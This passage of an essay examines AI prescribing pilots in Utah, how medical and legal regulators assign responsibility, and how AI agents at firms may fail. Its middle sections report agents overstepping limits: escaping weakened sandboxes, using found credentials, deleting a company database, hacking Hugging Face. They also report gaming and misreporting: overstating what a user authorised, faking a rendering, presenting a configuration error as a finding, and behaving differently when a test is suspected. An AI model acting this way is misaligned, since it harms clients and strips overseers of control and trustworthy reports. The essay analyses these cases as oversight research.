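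The evidence from before the pilot concerned a different task. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which its AI and the clinician proposed matching treatment plans in 99.2% of cases and the same top diagnosis in 81%. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study. Urgent-care patients usually arrive with a new complaint, so the study provides little evidence about whether the software would notice that a drug someone has taken for six years no longer suits them.

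The state has since tightened the first phase. Originally, the software would have moved to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Those could all have been for blood pressure and cholesterol, so the software could then have renewed a blood thinner before any doctor had checked how it handled one. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250 prescriptions, and moving on still requires the office's approval. The agreement lists at least nine classes of drugs, so if the groups match those classes, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in the first phase.

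Even 250 renewals without a serious error would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.2% in that class. That limit may be too low for the riskier drugs, because the agreement puts apixaban in the same class as aspirin, and aspirin renewals without serious errors would prove little about apixaban.

Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026. Any continuation needed a decision from the office, which may grant up to two 12-month extensions. Flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, have come off the list. Two more companies, Legion Health and August AI, also have renewal pilots, and about 40 further proposals await evaluation, according to the slides.

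### Nolla and the first prescription

A renewal continues a decision that a doctor once made. In Nolla Health's pilot, which Utah approved in October 2026, no doctor makes that initial decision. The AI assesses a patient's acne and chooses the first treatment. The service starts at $4.99 a month.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The state's own summary differs in some details:

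| Stage | Doctors' part, according to Bruce | Doctors' part, according to the state |
|---|---|---|
| First | Approve every prescription for 100 patients | Two independent doctors approve every prescription |
| Second | Review decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient | Review decisions weekly, afterwards |
| Third | Check a weekly sample | Check a monthly sample of at least 10% |

The state says Nolla can't leave the first stage until it shows that its AI agrees with the doctors at least 95% of the time and hasn't missed any "hard stops", which are conditions that rule a patient out. The second test matters more because two dermatologists might reasonably choose different creams, but overlooking a pregnancy would be a plain mistake.

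The AI can prescribe only creams and other topical treatments, and must turn away or refer anyone under 18, anyone pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to having doctors review everything.

The state also seems to have learned from Doctronic's terms of service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from limiting its liability for medical harm in its user terms and requires it to submit those terms for review before launch. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the AI is already prescribing for some patients. The agreement lasts 12 months from launch, so it should run into autumn 2027 unless someone ends it sooner.

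The two pilots show a weakness in the federation's chart, which doesn't account for the danger of the drug. Diagnosing acne and choosing a drug is closer to the full practice of medicine than repeating someone else's prescription, so judged by function, Nolla's AI should get more scrutiny. But a poor choice of acne cream will usually cause sore skin, while a wrongly renewed blood thinner can kill. Doctronic used this ambiguity in its application, which cited the federation's policy in support and argued that routine refills were lower-risk and deserved less scrutiny. A board that wanted to apply the chart to these products would have to add drug risk to it.

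### How the profession responded

The federation now treats the 2024 policy as a starting point. On 19 May, the Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) announced a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, particularly for AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. The group will also look at state pilot schemes like Utah's and at services sold directly to patients. The federation had not published a timeline when it announced the group.

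The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members in internal medicine, wrote to Utah's medical board in June. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe, effective and equitable. The college made the useful point that an evaluation should test more than whether the software agrees with doctors. It should also test whether the software misses significant problems, or wrongly approves or denies refills. The college also noted that reviewers had rejected some renewals the AI had approved, or asked for more information. In a later phase, those renewals would have gone straight to a pharmacy.

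The American Medical Association has made a similar argument for longer, partly through its choice of words. Since 2018 it has preferred the term "augmented intelligence" in its policy, to stress that the technology should assist doctors.

In July, eleven organisations brought the argument back to licensing in a letter to the federation, published by the consumer group Public Citizen (2026). They wrote that "no software application holds a medical license" and asked boards to oppose AI renewal systems until regulators have reviewed their legality and safety. They also asked boards to require records of when doctors override or reject the AI. These records would be a practical way to check whether doctors are supervising the AI or just signing off on its decisions. If a doctor has approved 3,000 renewals without changing one, either the software is remarkably accurate or the doctor is not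 supervising it.

Medical boards usually oversee doctors, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices. The letter cites legal scholars who think that prescribing software is probably a medical device, but the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Much of the oversight is therefore left to a small state office.

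### Licensing the machine

Another way to close the gap would be to license the software. Utah's slides for the medical board list this as one of four long-term models to evaluate. Under that model, the FDA would assess the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then enforce standards as it does for doctors. A related bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI count as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the product.

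A licence would give boards something to suspend, and the staged pilots already resemble a residency. But a company can replace its model overnight after it passes an examination, so a board would have to decide which updates require a new one. Suspending a system could also affect far more patients than suspending one doctor. If the system handled half a state's renewals, thousands of people could be left without their tablets, and a board might hesitate to suspend it even with good reason.

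Losing a licence would also not punish a program, so the penalty would fall on the company. Licensing the company for a defined service may be simpler. Utah's agreements come close to this, although the state insists that they are not licences and create no right to continue.

The United Kingdom has the same gap under different law. The General Medical Council (GMC) registers doctors and can remove them from the register, but like the American boards it has no authority over software. Its 2021 guidance on prescribing holds doctors responsible for the prescriptions they sign. UK medicines law lists the kinds of professional who may prescribe, and software isn't among them. The GMC couldn't waive that list for one company as Utah waived its rules, so a company like Doctronic operating there would need either ministers to change the law or a human prescriber for every renewal.

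The English health service eases the refill problem in another way. A family doctor can authorise up to a year of repeat supplies at once, and the pharmacist asks the patient a few questions before handing over each one. The doctor has made a decision about that particular patient, though perhaps eleven months earlier. In Britain, the GMC regulates only individuals and has no power to authorise medical companies, whereas the solicitors' regulator authorises firms and has approved one that delivers its services through AI.

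### Safety or territory

Doctors say they oppose autonomous prescribing to protect patients, but a sociologist might suspect that they are also protecting their work. Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions compete for jurisdiction, meaning accepted control over a kind of task. They defend it by showing that the task needs expert judgement, and they are vulnerable where the work looks routine.

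The dispute in Utah fits this account closely. Doctronic's application calls refills "repetitive administrative tasks", while the medical board's letter calls them clinical decisions. The description that prevails will largely determine who may do the work. All 11 signatories of the letter are doctors or physician assistants, and much of it concerns the failure to consult them. The July letter goes further and argues that state technology offices should defer to licensing boards on medical practice.

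But if territory means income, refills are an odd thing to fight over. Doctors complain about refills, and Doctronic's application cites an American Medical Association article on how practices could save two hours a day by handling them differently. A profession guarding its fees would worry more about Nolla, which could replace paid visits for acne. Still, doctors may be resisting the first small case because of what might follow.

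There is also direct evidence that the safety concerns were real. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards named particular drugs, and the state's own experts agreed with enough of these concerns to remove flecainide and propose new checks on blood thinners. Several of the groups behind the July letter, such as the National Health Law Program and Social Security Works, don't represent doctors. In its 2024 policy, the federation warned boards against overreach and told doctors not to undervalue AI, which would be unlikely advice from a profession determined to keep machines out.

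Concern for safety seems to explain most of the doctors' objections, while protecting their professional territory seems to explain more of their preference about who makes the decision. The two motives are difficult to separate in the American College of Physicians' letter, which asks for both independent evidence of safety and "appropriate physician oversight". If oversight means that a doctor reviews each renewal beforehand, no amount of evidence could justify an autonomous system.

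A fair test would compare harms, including those from running out of medicine, between patients who renew through the software and similar patients who renew through an ordinary clinic. If the software did better, a board that still insisted on a doctor's approval would need some reason other than safety. The benchmarks in Doctronic's agreement cover how often the AI approves requests, how often doctors agree with it, how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human, whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy, how long that takes and how satisfied patients are. Doctronic must also report any adverse outcome it learns of, but the benchmarks don't measure harm or include a comparison group of clinic patients.

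## Mistakes and unauthorised actions: what the guidance expects to go wrong

Most professional guidance focuses on bad answers and leaked secrets, and much less on systems that do something nobody allowed. Similarly, Doctronic's benchmarks would show if its software often disagreed with doctors, but not if it opened records a patient never agreed to share, as long as the renewal itself was right.

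### The failures the drafters had in mind

The main dangers in the bar documents of 2023 and 2024 are invented or mistaken text, bias, and lawyers typing client information into insecure systems. The FRC's three risk headings all concern audit quality, and the medical federation's duties mainly address bad advice.

The bars' 2026 documents go further. Oregon describes a premature engagement letter, California warns about leaks between clients' matters, and Florida describes a calendar agent that records meetings.

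In each of these examples, the lawyer gave the agent too much access or too loose a goal, and the agent did what its setup allowed. The natural remedy is a better setup, such as Alabama's written list of the tasks an agent may perform autonomously. Such a list works only if the agent keeps to it, which the committees assume without saying so. Alabama's bar also tells lawyers to audit the activity logs, which might show a firm that an agent had acted outside the list.

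### Wrong answers, unauthorised actions and disobeyed instructions

Suppose the woman with the car accident can't remember the exact date, and the intake assistant needs it to book a meeting.

It might misread the police report she sends and give her the wrong deadline for suing. That is a wrong answer.

The AI might instead find a lawyer's saved login for a police records service in a shared folder and use it to get the right date. This would be an unauthorised action because nobody had given the AI permission to use the login, even though nobody had told it not to.

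Or it might disobey an instruction by writing to her insurer after the firm has told it never to write to insurance companies. The message is polite and accurate, and the insurer replies with the date.

In the last two cases, a lawyer who checked only the date would be satisfied with the assistant's work. But preventing a repeat may require a different fix in each case. A new instruction might be enough to stop the assistant from using logins. The firm already had an instruction about insurers, so it would do better to block their addresses.

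The failure doesn't require a motive, although the word "disobeyed" may suggest defiance. The instruction may have dropped out of the text the model was working from, as in the FRC's account of goal drift, or the model may have given it less weight than the goal of booking a meeting.

Whether an action counts as unauthorised or as disobeying an instruction also depends on what the firm wrote down. If the standing instructions include "use only the accounts we have given you", using the lawyer's login disobeys them. A breach of confidentiality can result from a mistake, a disobeyed instruction or an unauthorised action, so a firm can't work out which safeguard it needs from guidance that lists "confidentiality" as a single risk.

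### What each safeguard can catch

| Safeguard | Wrong answer | Unauthorised action | Disobeyed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the finished work | Often | Rarely, because the work may be correct | Rarely, for the same reason |
| Clearer instructions | Sometimes | Often, if they cover the case | Not reliably |
| Software limits on what the agent can open and send | No | Yes, if the limits hold | Yes, if the limits hold |
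| A person's approval before certain actions | If the person can see the mistake | If the action triggers a stop | If the action triggers a stop |
| Comparing the log with the agent's permissions | No | Yes, afterwards | Yes, afterwards |

Courts and bars insist most on checking citations, but this review would not detect the problem if an agent used a partner's password without authorisation to get into a paid legal database. Every case the agent found there would be real, and every quotation could be exact.

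Software limits have the opposite weakness, because they can block unauthorised actions but not mistaken advice. An assistant that can open only one mailbox can still wrongly tell the woman that she has plenty of time to sue.

Requiring approval works best for actions that affect outsiders, since a firm is likely to hold those until someone approves them. California's bar relies on access limits to control which files an agent opens, so if a limit fails, the agent may read a file without anyone having to approve it.

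Checking a log for errors is also different from checking it for unauthorised actions. An entry showing that the assistant logged in to the police records service at 11:04 looks routine unless the reader knows which accounts the assistant was allowed to use. A simple program with a list of permitted accounts could flag the entry immediately, and it could check every entry, whereas a lawyer would check only a few.

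### Agents that reach past their limits in tests

The best evidence that agents exceed their authority comes from the companies that make them. Developers often run an agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks the agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests whether a model stays inside. The testers deliberately weaken a sandbox, give the model a routine task in it, and place something outside that would help the model finish.

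Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of these cases. They went on to misaligned behaviour (roughly, behaviour the people in charge wouldn't want) far less often than earlier models did.

Anthropic has also published figures on how often models use what they can reach outside a sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model, and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. These rates can be consistent with the much higher rates for reaching outside, because a model can get out of a sandbox without using anything it finds there.

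The fall from 39% to 3.1% is an improvement. Ordinary customers may benefit too, because Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the public under the name Fable 5.2, with stricter safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the 3.1% figure is too low an estimate for a real situation with the same temptation.

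Some cases of models reaching outside the sandbox may be closer to unauthorised actions than to disobeyed instructions. One remedy O'Rahilly and Kaviani tested was describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, which would be pointless if models always had this information. Another was giving the model a way to report a weakness in the sandbox. A good office manager similarly tells a new paralegal what is off limits and whom to ask.

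The third remedy, which Anthropic already uses in many of its products, automatically checks each action before it runs. It resembles a control point with software in place of the human. The remedies made models reach outside up to 96% less often. With a 96% reduction, a model that had reached outside in a third of cases would do so in about 1.3%.

OpenAI's recent models show that progress can reverse. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI described the model as significantly better at restraining its own behaviour, so that users could delegate to it with more confidence. OpenAI had designed a new test for this, based on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online.

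The next version seems to have been worse. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

OpenAI's tests caught this before the planned release, which counts in favour of relying on developers. But it also means that a law firm's newer model may be better at drafting and worse at following instructions. An audit firm that repeats only the accuracy tests when recertifying an updated tool could miss such a change.

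### Agents that exceed their authority in daily use

Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use its models, which is less artificial than testing them in weakened sandboxes. In a September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described rare cases in which the model bypassed safety or permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started helper agents without the usual permission checks.

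These events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions (individual responses from the model). The model overreached to finish the user's task, but Anthropic's monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception.

The overstated authorisations can mislead anyone who supervises an agent. Suppose a member of staff at the law firm reviews the assistant's messages before they are sent, and the assistant describes one as "approved by the supervising lawyer". If the staff member accepts that claim without checking it, the review has failed. The record of what a lawyer approved should therefore come from the firm's own system, which the agent can't write to.

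A rate of 0.01% is low, but agents take many steps. The intake assistant takes 1,000 a day. If each step is one completion and the same rate applies, there would be at most one such event every ten days, or 25 in a working year of 250 days. A lawyer who read 60 randomly chosen log entries would have about a 0.6% chance of finding one. Reading 60 every working day for a year would raise the chance to about 78%, but the lawyer would probably still miss most of them.

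The rate at a law firm could be quite different. Anthropic's staff probably give their models harder jobs and wider access than an intake assistant has, which would make the firm's rate lower. But Anthropic counted only the events its monitoring caught, and most law firms have no such monitoring.

Andon Labs, an AI research startup, put a version of Claude in charge of a shop in San Francisco with human employees. *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), in which the human resources firm Employment Practices Solutions summarises a report in *Time*, says the agent dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had taken a while to act because the employee handbook had "disappeared" from its working memory.

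This wasn't an unauthorised action, and many human managers would have dismissed the same person sooner. But a handbook can also limit what the manager may do. If this one had required the owner's consent for every dismissal, the same lapse could have led the agent to dismiss someone without asking. A firm that keeps an important limit only in an agent's instructions runs the same risk, particularly on long jobs.

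### How well agents do professional work

Tests of agents on real work suggest that wrong answers are still by far the most common failure. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on 11 tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that work by the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

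One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes was to set the output limit too low in a pilot experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The error would have been easy to miss, because readers of the write-up would have had to check the settings to discover that the finding was false.

In November, Epoch published results for six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 65%. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a risk for any firm that plans to let a model check its own drafts.

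These results seem odd given what the same models can do elsewhere. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists among their achievements a 30-hour formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which put it into a form a computer can check. A proof checker rejects each faulty step, so the model can keep trying until everything passes. An agent writing to a frightened client has no comparable check on whether its letter has the right emphasis.

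The figure is lower for freelance work, though the models tested are older. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an agent's work on a real project with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, roughly double the rate of Opus 4.8. When the index was first released, the best agent's rate was 2.5%. The projects include architecture, video and web apps, so they are weak evidence about contracts or tax returns.

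In that test, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that an evaluator could catch this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. In an audit, the equivalent would be a neat summary of tests that the agent never ran.

Tests that include professional work don't always rank models in the same order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law and finance, although it had finished well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. The paper also found it bad at software engineering, so a model can rank high overall and still be weak in one field. If the tasks were spread evenly, about 19 would be in law, and even a model that got all 19 right could have a true error rate of up to about 15%.

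Models look stronger at medical diagnosis, as in the *AI Consilium* trial, but choosing a diagnosis from a prepared case is a much narrower task than managing a clinic's inbox.

The drafters therefore had good reason to put accuracy first. An agent whose work needs correcting on nearly every open-ended task will cause more trouble through its mistakes than through unauthorised actions, which Anthropic detected in fewer than one completion in 10,000. The frequencies aren't strictly comparable, because one task may take hundreds of completions. A single unauthorised action can also do serious harm, for example if the agent sends the trucking company's file to the woman the company is about to face in court.

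### Whether the test rates apply to a law firm or clinic

A lawyer could fairly object that Anthropic's test is a poor guide to how an intake assistant will behave, because the testers deliberately weakened the sandbox and put something useful outside it. An assistant that can read one mailbox, see free and busy times in a calendar and send replies has no saved login to find. Doctronic's software has a similarly narrow job. Neither 3.1% nor 39% is a sensible estimate of how often such a tool will exceed its authority.

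The objection is right about narrow tools, but many firms will probably buy something broader. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising calendars and drafting summaries in the user's email. A lawyer who gives a general agent access to the whole mailbox and the shared drive has accidentally recreated much of the test. The agent has a routine task but can also open old passwords, other clients' files and a partner's notes on a settlement. In a clinic, the drive might hold every patient's records, and opening the wrong one may be a breach of privacy even if the agent doesn't share it.

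How often an agent oversteps depends on how often it gets the opportunity and how often it takes it. The tests supply the opportunity every time and so measure only the second of these. An illustrative calculation for the intake assistant, with its 50 inquiries a day, shows how much the first matters:

| Inquiries that offer a temptation | Model takes it 39% of the time | Model takes it 3.1% of the time |
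|---|---|---|
| One in 10 (broad access) | About twice a day | About once a week |
| One in 1,000 (narrow access) | About once every seven weeks | About once every 21 months |

The percentages come from tests, but the shares of inquiries that give a model an opportunity to overstep are guesses, and a model may be less likely to use a login in a shared folder than whatever the testers left outside the sandbox. If the guesses are right, the older model with narrow access oversteps less often than the newer one with broad access. A small firm can't influence how a vendor trains its models, but before switching an agent on, it can check the folders the agent could open and move any passwords elsewhere.

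## Holding the professional fully responsible

Suppose the law firm never checks those folders, and its AI intake assistant uses a partner's saved password to get into a police records service. Bars, medical boards and audit regulators all hold the professional responsible for what the AI did. Mohebbi and Brewer call this the foundational principle of California's 2026 guidance, under which an attorney "remains fully responsible for all outputs and work product", however much of it AI produced.

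A month earlier, the state bar's chief prosecutor, George Cardona, had used the same phrase more narrowly, saying that attorneys "remain fully responsible for verifying the accuracy of their work" (Daily Journal, *State Bar charges 3 attorneys over AI-generated fake citations*, 2026). A lawyer who checks carefully and still misses an error has met Cardona's standard but is responsible for the error under the guidance's wording.

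### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the assistant tells the woman with the car accident that she has plenty of time to sue. She believes it, and the deadline passes. Saying that the lawyer is responsible could mean any of these:

- **The lawyer had a duty to take care** in choosing, limiting, testing and monitoring the assistant. A lawyer can breach this duty without hurting anyone.
- **The lawyer or the firm must pay.** To win a malpractice claim, the woman would generally have to show that the firm owed her a duty, that it was careless, and that she would have won her case against the other driver.
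- **The bar may discipline the lawyer.** Discipline exists to protect the public, so it doesn't require her to prove a financial loss.
- **The lawyer deserves moral blame**, which depends on what they knew and what they could have done.

A firm can owe money without deserving blame, for example when a careful employee makes a mistake. A lawyer who gives an untested agent every client file and, by luck, causes no harm owes nobody anything but has still behaved badly.

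Doctors have argued over these meanings too. *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024) reports that when the medical federation adopted its AI policy, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, objected that it made the physician "solely liable" for harm. He wanted "shared liability". But courts decide who pays, not the federation, and Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Payne that the key question in court would be whether the doctor departed from the standard of care and harmed the patient. The policy could still influence what courts consider the standard of care, so Ehrenfeld had some reason to worry.

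### How much fault discipline requires

California's rules on competence and diligence generally don't punish a single ordinary lapse, so prosecutors have to show more than a bad result.

The State Bar of California's *Notice of Disciplinary Charges* (2026) accuses Steven Romeyn of filing a brief full of false citations in a personal injury case. Romeyn had told the court that he didn't know anyone had used AI on the draft, and that he had verified several but not all of the citations. The notice alleges that he "knew or was grossly negligent in not knowing" that the brief contained fabricated authority, which makes his state of mind part of the charge.

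Sepideh Ardestani admitted a similar degree of fault in her settlement with the bar, the State Bar Court of California's *Stipulation re Facts, Conclusions of Law, and Disposition*. She had "recklessly and with gross negligence" filed a motion without verifying its citations. *Calif. Atty Agrees To Discipline From State Bar Over AI Errors* (Konnath, 2026) reports the same finding about another Los Angeles lawyer.

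Fault is fairly easy to prove in these cases, because looking up a citation takes a minute and lawyers have known about invented ones since 2023. Fault would be harder to prove if an agent did something unexpected. The law firm might give its assistant one mailbox, keep all passwords out of reach, test it on 200 invented inquiries and read its log every week, and the assistant might still exploit an unknown flaw in the mail software and open another client's file.

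The imagined case has a real precedent. During a test, OpenAI's agents found an unknown vulnerability, broke out of their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). A prosecutor would struggle to call the imagined lawyer grossly negligent, and the lawyer would have made the reasonable efforts that Rule 5.3 requires of supervisors. The lawyer would still be fully responsible under California's guidance, but the bar might have no offence to charge.

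Much depends on how precisely the lawyer must have been able to foresee the harm. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. A coding agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's main database. Hardly anyone would have predicted that sequence, but it was predictable that an agent might use a credential it could find, and the company could have kept the token elsewhere.

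Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence of poor safeguards. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, suggests by contrast that if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders, negligence may be the wrong framework for the harm that remains. Monroy's point probably fits most accidents so far, because someone can usually name the missing safeguard afterwards. As firms adopt the obvious safeguards, more of the remaining accidents will be ones that reasonable care could not have prevented.

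### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), 18 years before ChatGPT came out. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that learns can come to behave in ways its maker did not write and can't predict.
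3. The person operating it can't predict or control that behaviour either.
4. So nobody can fairly answer for some of the harm such machines do.

Matthias didn't think society could realistically give up these machines, so he concluded that it faced a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not fill.

The argument applies even if an intake assistant doesn't learn on the job, because it depends only on unpredictability, and nobody can predict every message the assistant will write. The argument's weak point is the phrase "well enough" in its first step. A lawyer can't control the assistant's next sentence but can make sure that it never reaches an insurer. Dog owners and employers of teenagers have about that much control, and people hold them responsible for much of what their dogs and employees do.

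The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried instead that the wrong person would get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She argued that when the system fails, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, suddenly had to do so with confusing readings. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only them leaves out the system that put them in that position.

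A junior lawyer who has to approve 150 of the assistant's messages a day could end up in a similar position, and so could the doctor named on an AI renewal in the later phases of Utah's pilot. Adding a human in the loop can make this worse, because the firm then has a record of who clicked "approve", even if that person saw only a payee and an amount and had no way to spot the fraud.

### Whether the professional should answer anyway

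A law firm chooses to install an intake agent to save money, so it seems fair that the firm should also bear the losses. This is a strong reply to Matthias when the partners who chose the agent are the people who answer for it, but a much weaker one when that person is an employee who didn't choose it. Payne notes that the medical federation's policy holds the doctor responsible even if a hospital supplied the AI. Cohen was surprised by that emphasis and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI badly.

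Employers already have to pay compensation for wrongs their staff commit at work, even if they hired and supervised them carefully. The same principle doesn't apply to professional discipline, so a bar doesn't suspend a partner for a well-supervised paralegal's careless mistake. An employer's liability also normally depends on the employee having done something wrong, and courts have no settled standard of care for a program.

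A clear rule also gives the person who sets up the agent a reason to be careful, and avoids arguments over algorithms after each accident. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that people who pay only when they are negligent have a reason to take precautions, while people who must pay for harm even when they were careful also have a reason to ask whether the activity is worth doing. That second incentive is useful when an agent poses risks that no precaution can remove.

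These are better arguments for making the firm pay than for disciplining a careful lawyer. Suspending someone who took every reasonable precaution shows other lawyers no further precaution to take, and may lead them to keep quiet about incidents.

### From *Mata v. Avianca* to the 2026 suspensions

Courts began applying the rule to generative AI with *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Steven Schwartz had used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases it cited. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find some of the cases, the two men filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem early.

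In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum case, the Ninth Circuit reasoned in much the same way but imposed a heavier penalty. The lawyer Mike Sethi had signed briefs that cited two nonexistent cases and misdescribed several real ones. Unlicensed law graduates had written the briefs. The firm prohibited AI, and its two lawyers, Sethi and William Rounds, didn't normally check the graduates' citations.

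The judges wrote that lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing", not while researching or drafting. Not knowing about the AI therefore didn't excuse Sethi, whose signature attested that he had reviewed the brief. The court suspended both lawyers from practising before it for six months, but attributed the severity mainly to what they did afterwards. They had described the invented cases as typing errors, and Rounds had told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that someone might have. The clients had meanwhile won their petition.

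Other courts have also focused on who signed the document. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that a federal judge in Kansas fined four lawyers a total of $12,000, and that three of them had signed AI-assisted documents without checking them. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports that a California appeal court fined a lawyer $7,500 and held that whoever signs a brief is responsible for its contents, whether or not AI was involved.

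The three matters that California's bar announced in April 2026, involving Ardestani, Romeyn and Omid Khalifeh, fit the same pattern. Khalifeh faces six counts for allegedly citing a nonexistent case in a trademark dispute and falsely certifying that he had verified it. Ardestani agreed to a 30-day suspension and ten hours of technology training. Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports that she had told the court her errors came from handwritten notes, and that she denied AI caused them. According to her settlement, it is still "unclear" how the false citations got into the motion. The bar could discipline her without settling that question because she had signed the motion without checking it.

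Discipline remains uncommon. Daily Journal's *When AI gets lawyers in trouble, sanctions and State Bar discipline loom* counted 806 decisions in Charlotin's database in mid-January 2026, 312 of them involving lawyers. At least 186 decisions imposed a monetary sanction and 70 led to a referral to a regulator. Even if all 70 referrals concerned lawyers, fewer than a quarter of the lawyers' cases led to one.

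All these decisions depend on the lawyer's signature, and an agent can remove that step. Under the federal rules, a filing made through a lawyer's electronic account, with the lawyer's name on it, counts as signed if the lawyer authorised it. If an agent finds the lawyer's login and files a motion overnight, the lawyer could argue that they never authorised it and so never signed it. A court might reply that leaving the login within reach was careless, but carelessness is a different charge from signing a false document. California's ban on autonomous filing avoids the problem for court documents, but it doesn't help with the intake assistant's emails, which nobody signs.

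### Cases about what an AI system did

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case that involved no signature, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could book at full price and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow that, and the airline refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the claim. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. A small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and this one still rests on the airline's carelessness.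 But nobody at Air Canada read the answer before Moffatt did, so the case is closer to that of the intake assistant than any of the false briefs are.

Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court took a similar view in June 2026, holding Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejecting the defence that "users can check for themselves". A court would presumably also reject a law firm's defence that the woman should have looked up the deadline herself.

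In both cases the harm came from false text, but *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which a federal appeals court decided in August 2026, concerned an agent's actions. Perplexity's browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI off the site and sued under the federal anti-hacking law when Perplexity didn't.

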